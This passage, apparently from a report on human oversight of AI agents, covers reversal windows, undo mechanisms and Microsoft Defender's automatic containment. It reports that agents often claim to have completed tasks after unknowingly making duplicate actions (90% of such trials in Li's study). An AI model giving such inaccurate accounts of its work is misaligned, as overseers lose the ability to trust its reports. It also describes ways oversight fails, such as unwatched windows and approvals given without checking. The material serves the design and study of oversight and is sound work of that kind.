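In their SQLite tests, an ordinary rollback command had no effect because the tool had already committed the update. For a safer reversal, they saved the old value and wrote a command that restored it only if the row still contained what the agent had written. The command restored an untouched row, preserved later edits to other rows, and did nothing if somebody had since changed the same row.

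Putting the check and the change in one command also helps prevent another person from writing between the two. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test this, because their later edits happened one at a time. Their files and databases were also small and artificial. The results show that these failures can occur, but not how often they would in a company's systems.

### A firewall rule and a colleague

Suppose a shop's firewall reads its rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. At 02:00 the agent sees repeated login attempts from a range of addresses. It saves the rule set and adds a rule at the top that blocks the range. At 02:20 a colleague adds a rule above that one to let a contractor log in from a single address and repair a database. At 02:40 the analyst learns that the blocked range belongs to a cloud provider and that the shop's payment company also uses it to send confirmations,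 so the block has to be removed.

| Way of undoing it | The agent's block | The colleague's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Load the saved rule set | Gone | Gone, and the contractor loses access |
| Delete the top rule | Stays | Gone, and the contractor loses access |
| Delete the rule with the agent's recorded identifier | Gone | Stays |

Deleting the top rule seems to be more than a careless slip, since Waghmare and Sufi reproduced the same error in Git. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, an instruction to go back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's. A guard that checked for a newer commit blocked the reversal.

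Using the identifier works here because the two rules are independent. Suppose instead that the colleague had added a rule below the block that allowed logins from any address, relying on the block to keep out the suspicious range. Deleting the block would preserve the colleague's rule but expose the login page to that range. A three-way merge wouldn't catch this, because the two rules are on different lines.

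The reversal should therefore show the analyst every rule added since 02:00 before it deletes anything. In this case the analyst might do better to leave the block in place and add an exception above it for the payment company. Either way, the firewall should accept the change only if the rule set has not changed since the analyst looked at it, because another rule could be added while they are reading.

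An older approach restores later work after the reversal instead of trying to leave it undisturbed. In 2003, Brown and Patterson described an undo function for email system operators. The operator rewinds the system to a point before the mistake, repairs the fault and replays what users did afterwards. For the firewall, this would mean loading the saved rules and then re-adding the colleague's rule.

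Replay requires a record of everybody's operations, not just the agent's, and the operations have to make sense in the repaired system. An instruction to allow the contractor's address would still work, but one to edit "the second rule" might change the wrong rule. Replay can also produce results that differ from what people have already seen. A user might look for an email they read an hour ago and find that the repaired filter has removed it.

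### When a runtime treats an effect as final

Atomix, Cordon and RAC are all designed to clean up after language-model agents, but they treat an agent's actions as final at different points.

| Runtime | When an effect becomes final | If compensation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | When the runtime commits the group of actions it belongs to | Marks the effect "unresolved" and reports it to the operator |
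| Cordon | When the whole task passes its checks and commits | Has no automatic remedy for an outside effect; keeps a record for audit or later compensation |
| RAC | At no fixed point; it stands unless a later error triggers a rollback | Stops the rollback and reports the error to the user |

Atomix gives each group of actions a number, *e*, that fixes its place in the order of work. Once a group is complete, Atomix allows no more additions to it. It then commits the group only when

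*frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that the group read or changed.

The frontier of a resource is a counter that reaches *e* only after all earlier work on that resource has finished. If two agents are working on the firewall, the one with the higher number has to wait for the other. If the lower-numbered agent has changed rules that the waiting agent relied on, the waiting agent has to abandon its work and try again. But Atomix tracks only the calls that pass through it, so it can't detect a rule that a colleague types at the firewall's own console.

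Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 simulated customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and giving each tool call a 30% chance of failure. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Six of the seven alternatives achieved between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which restored the agent's saved progress and replayed its calls, achieved 53%, and the gap between it and Atomix could easily be due to chance. The researchers built simplified versions of all the alternatives themselves, so the results can't be used to rank commercial products.

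Until Cordon can evaluate the task as a whole, it makes local changes in a private copy, called shadow state, and tracks how information moves from one step to the next. It can therefore stop a message that summarises a secret file, even if the message doesn't quote the file.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including mass deletions and leaks of secrets. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows to contain the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so it would probably miss some attacks that others devised. On subsets of two benchmarks of harmless tasks, an agent with Cordon succeeded about as often as an unprotected one.

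RAC first retries a failed call if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool, and if neither works, rolls back everything in its log. It can use compensation pairs that developers supply, or use a language model to find them. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this default because a harmless print command has no inverse and shouldn't halt every task. But the default is dangerous in incident response, because a rollback could finish without an error even though the agent had erased a disk.

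In the hardest test of RAC, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three. With the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC also failed all three. These runs are too few to show which model works better with RAC, but they show that RAC doesn't make recovery dependable.

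None of the three designs provides a reversal window as it stands. Atomix and Cordon finish their work at the commit, which may come seconds after the agent starts, and Cordon also delays the real change until its checks have passed. RAC reacts to errors in the agent's run rather than to an analyst's verdict. To offer a four-hour window, an operator would have to keep the saved state and inverses after the commit and give the analyst a way to use them. The window would also have to stay open after a tool reports success, because the action may have succeeded on the wrong laptop.

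### When nobody knows whether the action happened

When an agent sends a request and gets no answer, the request may never have arrived, or the service may have carried it out and the reply been lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $1,200 subscription renewal, where an agent that retries without checking may charge the customer twice.

In the researchers' main test, the service carried out each request but the agent never received the reply. Two small open-weight models retried without checking, which produced duplicates in 53% of 960 trials. The researchers then attached an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets a service recognise a repeat and ignore it. The duplicate rate fell only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised the keys. Those three tasks produced no duplicates.

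Stronger models are better at avoiding duplicate actions when they can look up what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials with nine recent models and six simulated services. When a reply got lost but the result was visible, frontier models told to act exactly once created duplicates in 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56%, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both went through.

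Li proves that checking alone can't solve this if there is no limit on how late a request may arrive. To guarantee that the job gets done when a request is lost, an agent must eventually resend it. If the first request was only delayed and arrives after the second, the action happens twice. If a service guarantees that requests finish within 60 seconds and that results show up within another 120, an agent can safely check after 180 seconds, but few services publish such limits. When every simulated service accepted idempotency keys, the duplicate rate across Li's trials fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

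This uncertainty can also make the reversal fail. If an agent has unknowingly rented two servers, cancelling the one in its log leaves the other running. Or a request might time out at 02:00, and the agent might find no server at 02:01 and record that there is nothing to undo. The server could still start at 02:02, and the company would pay for it until somebody noticed. The agent's own report may not reveal the problem. Li found that in 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

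The log should therefore have a status for "unknown", and the notification should report it. The agent can then look for evidence, wait, retry with the same key, compensate or hand the problem to a human. Zhu and colleagues tested whether advice from a planning program helped two language models choose what to do next. In 58 matched trials, the models completed nine tasks without the advice and 30 with it, which still left 28 unfinished. Software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The planner was given every possible outcome and delay in advance, information a real operator would seldom have.

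### Restarting from a checkpoint

Many systems save checkpoints of an agent's progress so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but does not undo its actions in the outside world. If the agent saved its progress at 02:00, emailed a supplier at 02:01 and crashed at 02:02, the restored agent has no record of the email and may send it again.

In the email trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, the design that restored checkpoints and replayed calls sent 200 of the 500 emails that should have been withheld. In a simulation with four agents, conflicting orders and a 30% failure rate, 25% of its runs had no errors of any kind, compared with 65% for Atomix. Yet it had almost matched Atomix on the customer-service tasks. How well it works depends largely on whether the agent's actions affect anything that a checkpoint doesn't cover.

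A log of outside effects, stored separately from the checkpoint, lets the restored agent look up what it has already done. Matching new calls to logged ones is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program, because the agent may word its second email differently or choose another tool. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that such changes get past checks for duplicates. It is safer to reuse the original idempotency key where the service supports one, and otherwise to have a human review any irreversible action before the agent resumes.

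### What nobody can take back

Some effects remain even when every part of the reversal works. Atomix can cancel a hotel booking, but the hotel may have turned another guest away in the meantime. It also can't guarantee that it will send either both or neither of two emails to different companies. If it sends the first and the second keeps failing, it can only record which one it sent.

Disclosure is the hardest action to reverse. Chen and colleagues describe an incident-response agent that reads logs containing an API key, which works like a password for software, and drafts a Slack message about the fault. Cordon can hold the message while it checks for the key. If a message containing the key had already gone out, deleting it would stop new readers from seeing the key but wouldn't remove any copies people had made.

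The company can cancel the key and issue a new one. This is compensation, and it works fairly well because a cancelled key no longer opens anything, but it doesn't undo what somebody already did with the key. A hospital has no similar remedy after an agent sends a patient's record to a stranger.

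## Setting the window and reaching a human in time

The reversal window has to last long enough for an analyst to learn of the agent's mistake and undo it, and it has to close before the reversal stops working. The operator therefore needs to work out a minimum and a maximum length.

### The minimum length

The window must be at least as long as the time from the agent's action to a completed reversal. Suppose on a slow weekday the notification takes 1 minute to arrive, the analyst takes 25 minutes to acknowledge it and 20 to decide, and the reversal takes 5. The total is 51 minutes, so a 30-minute window would close while the analyst was still deciding. The whole sequence took only 26 minutes in the laptop example, but the window also has to allow for slower nights.

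The operator should time the whole sequence, from the action to a confirmed reversal, and set the minimum window at a high percentile of those times, such as the 99th, within which 99 out of 100 cases finish. With an agent that acts 30 times an hour, about seven cases a day would still take longer than that.

Adding the percentiles of separate stages can give the wrong percentile for the total time. Suppose acknowledging takes five minutes in 92% of cases and an hour in the rest, and deciding follows the same pattern independently. The 90th percentile of each stage is five minutes, so adding them gives ten minutes. But at least one stage is slow in about 15% of cases, so the 90th percentile of the total is 65 minutes.

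The operator also has to count notifications that nobody answers. If analysts never respond to two in every hundred, no window is long enough for 99% of cases. If real reversals are too rare to measure, the operator has to run drills, including some at 03:00.

### The maximum length

Waghmare and Sufi set conditions for a reversal, such as a saved earlier state and the authority to restore it. These conditions can fail at different times, so the reversal window can last only until the first one fails.

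Suppose a maintenance job will reinstall every isolated laptop at 06:15. For the laptop isolated at 02:00, the system will delete the record of its network settings at 07:00, and the analyst's permission to reconnect it will expire at 08:00. The reversal window must close before the earliest of these events, the 06:15 reinstall, so closing it at 06:00 leaves 15 minutes to spare.

The operator has to estimate how soon people will build on the change, because later work doesn't follow a timetable. During the day, an employee without a laptop will go to the help desk, which might provide a replacement after two hours and copy the employee's files onto it. Reconnecting the old laptop would then leave two sets of files that don't match. The daytime window should therefore last between 51 minutes and two hours. If the help desk replaces the laptop sooner, the agent should tell the analyst that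 reconnecting the old one is no longer enough.

### When the analyst is asleep

If the analyst takes seven hours to acknowledge the notification on a slow night, the minimum window becomes 446 minutes. No window length then satisfies both limits, because the reversal would finish at 09:26, more than three hours after the maintenance job had reinstalled the laptop.

| Remedy | What happens to the laptop | Main drawback |
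|---|---|---|
| Longer window | The analyst can reconnect it by 09:26, if the maintenance job runs later and the settings record and the analyst's permission last until then | A false alarm lasts into the working day |
| Page a second person after 15 minutes | A colleague who is awake can reconnect it by 03:06 | Somebody has to be awake |
| Automatic lapse | It reconnects at 06:00 | A real intruder gets back in |
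| Approval-first at night | It stays connected until about 09:21 | A real intruder has seven hours to work |

The second row assumes that the colleague responds as quickly as the first analyst does during the day. This is realistic if the colleague works a night shift or lives in another time zone, but not if they are also asleep. If two people each miss one page in five, independently of each other, both will miss the same page one time in 25. The second person adds no protection if the pages are missed because the paging service has failed.

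For this laptop, the longer window is probably best. If its owner starts work at 09:00, they lose 26 minutes of work to a false alarm. To keep the window open until noon, the company would have to move the maintenance job to the afternoon and extend both the settings record and the analyst's permission past noon. A computer at a hospital's admissions desk is in use all night, so it needs a second person who is awake. Requiring approval first at night suits a routine patch that can wait until morning, but not a break-in.

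### How many actions people can check

The timeline so far is for an analyst with only one action to review. If an agent takes 30 actions an hour and each takes six minutes on average to check, the reviews take 180 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies three people and leaves no time for breaks or difficult cases.

Three people would also fall behind. Actions arrive irregularly, so a queue builds up whenever several come at once, and a team with no spare time can't clear it. According to a standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait for one reviewer is

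*s* × *u*/(1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 14 minutes at 70% busy, 54 minutes at 90% and 114 minutes at 95%. A window based on acknowledgement times from quiet weeks may therefore be too short in a busy one.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, three reviewers could handle 21 actions an hour, and 30 actions an hour would require five.

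Cummings and Mitchell also extend a formula for the number of robots one person can supervise. With waiting included, it is

*NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1,

where *NT* is how long a robot can work without attention, *IT* is how long a human needs to deal with it, and *WT* is how long it waits for that human. If an agent works for 54 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention, one person can supervise ten such agents, provided none of them ever waits. If each waits 12 minutes, the number falls to four.

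In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control fell by up to 67% when waiting times were included. The main cause of the waiting was that operators hadn't noticed an aircraft needed them. Even when the computer handled routine actions and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. Automating routine work therefore leaves a large part of the problem unsolved, because a human still has to notice when they are needed.

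There is no general figure for how much one person can supervise. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* notes that earlier estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles. In its own experiment, 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles, and Coventry University concluded that one person could manage five. The experiment tested monitoring separately from intervening. The number could be lower for an analyst, who also has to investigate and reverse actions.

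### A cap on open actions

An action is open until a human confirms or reverses it. The agent needs a cap on open actions, and the cap should allow for all of them being wrong, because a faulty detector can cause this.

Suppose one analyst has a four-hour window. Notification and acknowledgement take 26 minutes, which leaves 214. Each mistaken isolation takes six minutes to check and five to reverse, so the analyst could handle 19 by working without a pause, or 13 by working 70% of the time. Thirteen is therefore a reasonable cap for one analyst, and about 39 for three. For the sleeping analyst with a window until noon, the available time starts at 09:01, when they acknowledge the notification, so the cap is 11.

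When the agent reaches the cap, it should page more people and start asking for approval before it acts, or take a smaller step, such as blocking one outside address. A place under the cap should become free only when a human has made a decision. If places also became free whenever a reversal window closed, an unwatched agent could isolate 13 laptops every four hours, or 78 a day.

Attackers could also exploit a cap by setting off 13 harmless detections, then starting the real attack while the agent waits for approval. The operator can reserve part of the cap for machines where delay would do the most damage, but any fixed cap will sometimes stop the agent from correctly isolating a machine.

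### Too many alerts

False alarms quickly use up analysts' time. The detector described earlier raised 1,098 alerts, of which 99 were right. Checking all the alerts at six minutes each takes 110 hours, including 100 hours spent on harmless events. An analyst who has just dismissed ten false alarms will expect the next alert to be false and may check it less carefully.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the same point about approval requests in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They warn that constant requests can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent, and recommend saving human attention for actions that are consequential, uncertain or hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the user. Requiring approval before every action would therefore still overload people, with approval requests instead of notifications.

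The agent can reduce the analyst's load by grouping actions that have the same cause. If one faulty rule has isolated 12 laptops, the analyst needs one message listing all 12, and can decide about the rule before checking each machine. The agent also doesn't have to wake anybody for an action that can still be reversed in the morning, unless the action harms someone in the meantime, such as by cutting off the admissions desk. A corrected private file can be reported in a daily list.

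### What the notification should contain

At 02:01 the analyst may be reading on a phone, half asleep, so the message has to explain the action and what to do next.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Disconnected laptop 0417 from the network at 02:00 and signed its user out of company services |
| On what evidence | A program read stored passwords at 01:58; estimated probability of an attack 60%; link to the log entries |
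| Who is affected | One employee in accounts, due to start work at 09:00 |
| How to reverse it | Press "Reconnect"; allow five minutes; the user must sign in again |
| When the window closes | 06:00 London time; decide by 05:55 |
| What silence will do | The laptop stays offline and the day shift takes over the case |

The sign-out belongs in the message because people often overlook side effects. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each containing a conflict between what air traffic control or the pilots wanted and what the automation was going to do. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss it when the automation, in carrying out an instruction, did more than they expected.

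The evidence matters too. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, observes that cockpit systems tell pilots plenty about what the systems are doing but little about why. His examples include the 1994 Airbus crash at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode that made the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land, didn't understand why the aircraft was resisting them, and couldn't override the autopilot by pushing against the controls.

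An analyst and an agent could similarly keep undoing each other's actions. If the analyst reconnects the laptop at 02:26 while the backup program is still running, the agent may detect the program again and isolate the laptop a minute later. A reversal should therefore also stop the agent from repeating the action on the same evidence, and the agent should mention this in its notification.

The evidence should include the original log entries as well as the agent's summary. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that took an action may also write the justification for it. If the agent has mistaken a backup for data theft, its summary will probably repeat the mistake.

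However, putting everything on the screen can hide the important parts. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. The six items in the table should appear first, with the logs behind a link.

The message should give the window's closing time as a clock time, because "four hours left" is wrong if the analyst doesn't read it until 05:00. The decision deadline is five minutes before the window closes, to leave time for the reversal. The message should also have separate buttons for "I have seen this", "Keep" and "Reconnect", so that nobody mistakes an acknowledgement for a decision.

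### Who may reverse the action and who may object

Whoever receives the page should be able to reverse the action. Olson describes a pilot who is responsible for the aircraft but can't take every action needed to control it as being in a "responsibility-authority double bind". An analyst who can see that an isolation is wrong but must wake a manager for permission to reverse it is in the same position. If the company requires the manager's approval, the minimum window has to include the time needed to reach the manager.

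Reversing the agent's action should also be simple. Olson cites a survey in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, and the rest from taking manual control. A "Reconnect" button is therefore better than instructions for editing the agent's isolation rules.

If the window is still open when a shift ends, the next analyst inherits an action they didn't see happen. Olson notes that relief crews on long flights have the same problem with instructions the previous crew entered. The handover should list every action that can still be reversed and when its window closes, and the next notification should go to the person now on duty.

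The laptop's user shouldn't be able to reconnect it alone, because an intruder may be using the same account. But the user may know at once that the suspicious program was a backup, so they need a quick way to object. An email won't reach someone whose only computer is offline. A text message or a notice on the laptop's screen could give a case number and the help desk's phone number. The help desk would check the caller's identity by a method that doesn't rely on the suspect account, then page the analyst again.

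According to Shi and DiFranzo, affected people may need to know only what was done to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. They don't need the full log, which could expose other people's data and, in this case, reveal to an intruder what the agent had noticed. The company should still hear objections after the window closes. It may be unable to restore a reinstalled laptop, but it can lend the employee another one and correct the rule that caused the mistake.

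Public descriptions of agents rarely include ways to undo or challenge what an agent did. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and other sources. Records of an agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 of them, a way to recover from mistakes in two, and a way to challenge an action in one. They chose sources with detailed descriptions, so the counts can't be generalised to all agents, and some organisations may have unpublished procedures. Still, an operator who buys an agent can't assume that it comes with a way to challenge its actions.

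### Supervising by exception or by consent

Aviation researchers have compared two ways of supervising automation. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after a human agrees, as in approval-first systems. Under management by exception, it acts unless a human intervenes, which includes delayed execution and execute-then-notify.

*Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. This shift supports choosing the arrangement for each action, although a preference doesn't show which arrangement is safer.

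Requiring consent can fail as well. In Olson and Sarter's simulator study, pilots could refuse the automation's plans but often didn't notice that anything was wrong, especially under time pressure. A hurried analyst may likewise miss a problem in an approval request.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested management by exception more directly in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Each of 12 participants supervised four simulated armed drones with one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones prepared their weapons and fired automatically, but the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. This was delayed execution, so the experiment doesn't show how well people reverse an action that has already happened.

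At the highest level, the drones spent the least time waiting for attention. Operators at that level also scored significantly better in the busier scenario than those who received recommendations from the computer, but not significantly better than the other two groups. The recommendations distracted operators, who tried to perfect the whole schedule and fell behind. This is a reason for notifications to keep attention on the decision at hand.

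Across all levels, operators destroyed eight targets that headquarters had already cancelled, even though a red message and a sound had announced each cancellation. Operators made more of these errors with manual control and with the veto than at the two levels in between, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With only three people at each level, one careless participant could have produced the differences.

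In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, however, people operating several simulated remote vehicles performed better with consent than with manual control or exception. The two experiments used different tasks and displays, so neither shows which approach is better for an analyst checking isolated laptops.

### How people supervise software agents

More recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of its requests. They may be approving without looking, or most of the requests may deserve approval. We would need a count of the requests they should have refused to know which.

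Users also give the agent more freedom over time. According to Anthropic figures reported by Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) attributes part of the change to users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

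However, experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News. This fits a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is somewhat encouraging for execute-then-notify, but a programmer who interrupts Claude Code is usually watching it work, while the analyst at 02:00 is asleep. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

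### When nobody is watching the window

Critics can object that a reversal window nobody watches isn't human oversight. The company can point to a notification, a button and a four-hour limit, while in practice the agent acts alone. Shi and DiFranzo argue that records of an agent's actions can substitute for accountability when people have to check its work too late to intervene usefully. The notification may even make matters worse by letting the company blame the analyst for not responding.

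People often fail to check approval requests properly too, as Olson and Sarter found with pilots. Unlike a notification, though, an approval request still stops the agent when nobody reads it.

Another reply is that the action can lapse automatically. That makes a false alarm less costly, but it doesn't put a human in charge.

A company might also argue that isolating the laptop is worthwhile even if nobody can reverse it before morning. With $50,000 of damage at stake and only 26 minutes of the employee's time to lose, that may well be right. But this is an argument for letting the agent act alone, and the company should say so rather than use the reversal window to make a riskier action look supervised.

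The objection is correct about unwatched windows, but the operator can make the agent's authority depend on somebody being available. For example, the on-call analyst could confirm at 22:00 that they are taking over and will review any open actions by a stated time. If nobody confirms, the agent's cap falls to zero and it has to ask before acting, except for actions the company has openly decided it may take alone. An analyst who plans to sleep until 09:00 can supervise a window that closes at noon, but not one that closes at 06:00.

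## Automatic containment of attacks on accounts and devices

Security software already cuts off accounts and devices that an attacker seems to control, without waiting for human approval. Microsoft Defender, a family of security products for companies, has done this since November 2022 through a feature called automatic attack disruption. The customer's analysts can reverse each action afterwards.

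Microsoft builds the feature from several kinds of trained model, not a single language-model agent. They include graph models (which look for patterns in the links between accounts and devices), boosted decision trees (which combine many small yes-or-no tests), neural networks and small language models. Microsoft trains and tunes them on data from its security products, its research on attackers and its customers' past incidents. It doesn't explain which model makes which decision, so a customer can't tell whether a language model played a part in a particular lockout.

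### From scattered signals to a contained device

The software first links signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. For the laptop at 02:00, the signals might be a sign-in from an unusual country, a new rule forwarding the employee's email, and a program reading stored passwords. Each could have an innocent cause, but all three on one account are less likely to. The software then works out which accounts and devices the attacker is using to spread the attack and contains them, though it can pick the wrong device even when the attack is real.

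Microsoft gives a timeline for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, where an employee had opened a malicious file. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to link the alerts and choose a response, 14 more to start it, and 12 to cut the computer off. Nobody at QNET had to do anything during those 128 seconds.

The attacker's code was already running when the isolation took effect, but isolation stopped it from fetching more software or receiving instructions, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a human could have let the attacker steal passwords. That's plausible but can't be tested, because nobody can rerun the attack with a slower response. If an analyst had taken ten minutes to approve the isolation, the attacker would have had ten more minutes on one computer, and could have done anything from no harm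 to a great deal.

### Four kinds of containment

Attack disruption has four main actions, which leave different things working.

| Action | What it blocks | What keeps working | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Traffic between the suspect device and computers that run Defender | The device's traffic with anything else | Release it from containment |
| Isolate device | Most of the device's own network traffic | Its connection to Defender | Release it from isolation, or let the isolation lapse |
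| Disable user | Use of the account | Other people's accounts | Enable the user |
| Contain user | The account's access to computers that run Defender | The account itself, which stays enabled | Undo the containment |

Containing a device makes the company's other computers block communication with it, so the action suits a device that doesn't run Defender, such as a visitor's laptop. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the instruction can take up to five minutes to reach the other computers. If the device changes its network address, they block the new address and unblock the old one. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at once, because more could slow down the computers doing the blocking.

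Isolation works on the device itself, so the device must run Defender. Microsoft added automatic isolation in May 2026 as a preview, which customers can use before Microsoft considers it finished. It covers only employees' workstations. Defender stays connected, so analysts can keep investigating the isolated computer. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), points out that pulling the power plug would destroy evidence in the computer's memory, and that unplugging the network cable would leave a remote security team unable to see anything.

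Automatic isolation also lifts after a defined period, or sooner if staff release the device, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft's overview doesn't give the length of that period, so customers can't tell from it how long their analysts have to deal with the case.

Many companies run Active Directory on their own servers and copy its accounts to Entra ID in the cloud. Attack disruption disables such an account in both, so an analyst who reverses the action should check that the employee can use both again. Microsoft disables the account without the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's classes would require.

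Containing a user is a narrower action, in which the organization's protected computers restrict what the account can reach but the account stays enabled in the sign-in service. Microsoft aims to avoid disrupting ordinary business communication. When Microsoft introduced user containment in 2023, it stressed that the action works even on accounts with the highest level of permission.

For servers that everybody depends on, such as those that check passwords, the software can block only particular types of connection and only in one direction. This follows Horvitz's advice to do less when a mistake would do serious harm, but it leaves more routes open to an intruder who already controls the server.

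The software can also contain users before an attacker takes over their accounts, an action that became generally available in March 2026. Microsoft says it finds accounts at risk by combining activity records with information about exposed credentials. An employee might therefore lose access even though nobody has misused the account. False alarms are hard to define in that case, because if no attack follows, the containment may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

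### How staff find out and reverse it

After disrupting an attack, Defender tags the incident "Attack Disruption", puts a yellow banner on the incident's page and labels the affected accounts and devices. The tag also appears in the list of incidents, but somebody has to open Defender's portal to see any of this. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the tags also appear in emails, but only for staff who have subscribed to them. Without emails or some other alert, this is closer to keeping a log than to execute-then-notify. The feature is on by default, so a company could have the automatic action without ever having set up notifications.

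A notification also has to make clear that the software acted. CSO Online retells a case from spring 2025 that appears in Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. An employee had given away a password by typing it into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. When the analysts saw restrictions appearing across the network, they didn't realise that Defender was responsible. They took the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the company's security leaders.

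To reverse an action, an analyst opens the incident, selects the account or device and releases it. Analysts can also do this from the Action center, a page that lists what Defender and its operators have done. Microsoft promises that staff can reverse an action at any time.

But the release may fail. A computer that reaches the internet through a web proxy, an intermediary server that many companies use, might not recover from isolation. A computer that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network can lose contact with Defender's cloud service when isolated. Microsoft offers a script that forces the release of isolated computers that stop responding, but it works only on certain versions of Windows, only on the device it was made for, and for only three days. An administrator who can't connect to the computer remotely would need another way to get the script onto it.

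On Linux, adding or changing a rule in an isolated machine's own firewall ends the isolation. An administrator doing routine maintenance could therefore let an intruder back in without knowing that the machine was isolated.

Other automation can also undo the containment of an account without an analyst deciding to. Some companies run a job that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a job could re-enable a disabled account during the attack.

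### Choosing what the software may not touch

A company can exempt particular users, groups of devices and network addresses from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because an attacker who reaches an exempt asset will meet less resistance. To switch off the whole feature, the company has to open a support case and explain why. It still gets the alerts, but the software takes no action.

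The settings for groups of devices are easy to misread. Microsoft describes the level "Semi - require approval for all folders" as requiring approval for every remediation action, but explains elsewhere that attack disruption can still act without approval at the "Semi" levels. A hospital that chose this setting for its admissions desk, expecting to approve each action first, could still have the desk's devices disconnected without its approval. To exempt them, the hospital has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off automatic investigation for those devices.

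### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft says its containment actions have a confidence level of 99% or higher. It uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of a detector's alerts that are real attacks. Precision is more useful here than overall accuracy, which can be 99% even when most of a detector's alerts are false.

At exactly 99%, a company with 500 actions would have an average of five wrong ones. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of making none would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

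Mistakes may also come in groups, because the software makes one decision for a whole incident. Suppose the 500 actions belong to 50 incidents with ten actions each, and 1% of incidents are false alarms. The average is still five wrong actions, but the company now has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes, and each false alarm takes down ten accounts or devices together. A long run without trouble would therefore be weak evidence that the company was safe from a large mistake.

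Across all of Microsoft's customers, even a small error rate affects many people. Microsoft's *defender news* reports that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month. False alarms equal to 1% of that number would come to about 680 a month, and some could involve several employees.

The precision figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses. A hit can also count as correct because the attack was real, even if the software disabled the account of an uninvolved person. And an average over many companies may not hold for one with unusual software. A firm whose backup program reads stored passwords every night could get far more than 1% false alarms.

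Microsoft also assesses its own accuracy, sorting hits into true and false by combining the outputs of its machine-learning models, signals from its other products and the judgment of its experts. If the grading models share a blind spot with the models that raised the alarm, both will misclassify the same backup program. The experts may catch this, but Microsoft doesn't report how many hits they check. It tests new detectors without letting them act and releases them gradually, which should catch some of the worst faults.

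There is little independent evidence. The QNET case is a customer story on Microsoft's blog. In 2023, Microsoft reported that attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts and spared more than 6,500 devices since August of that year. Both figures are internal data, and neither has a comparison group to show how many devices the attackers would have encrypted without attack disruption.

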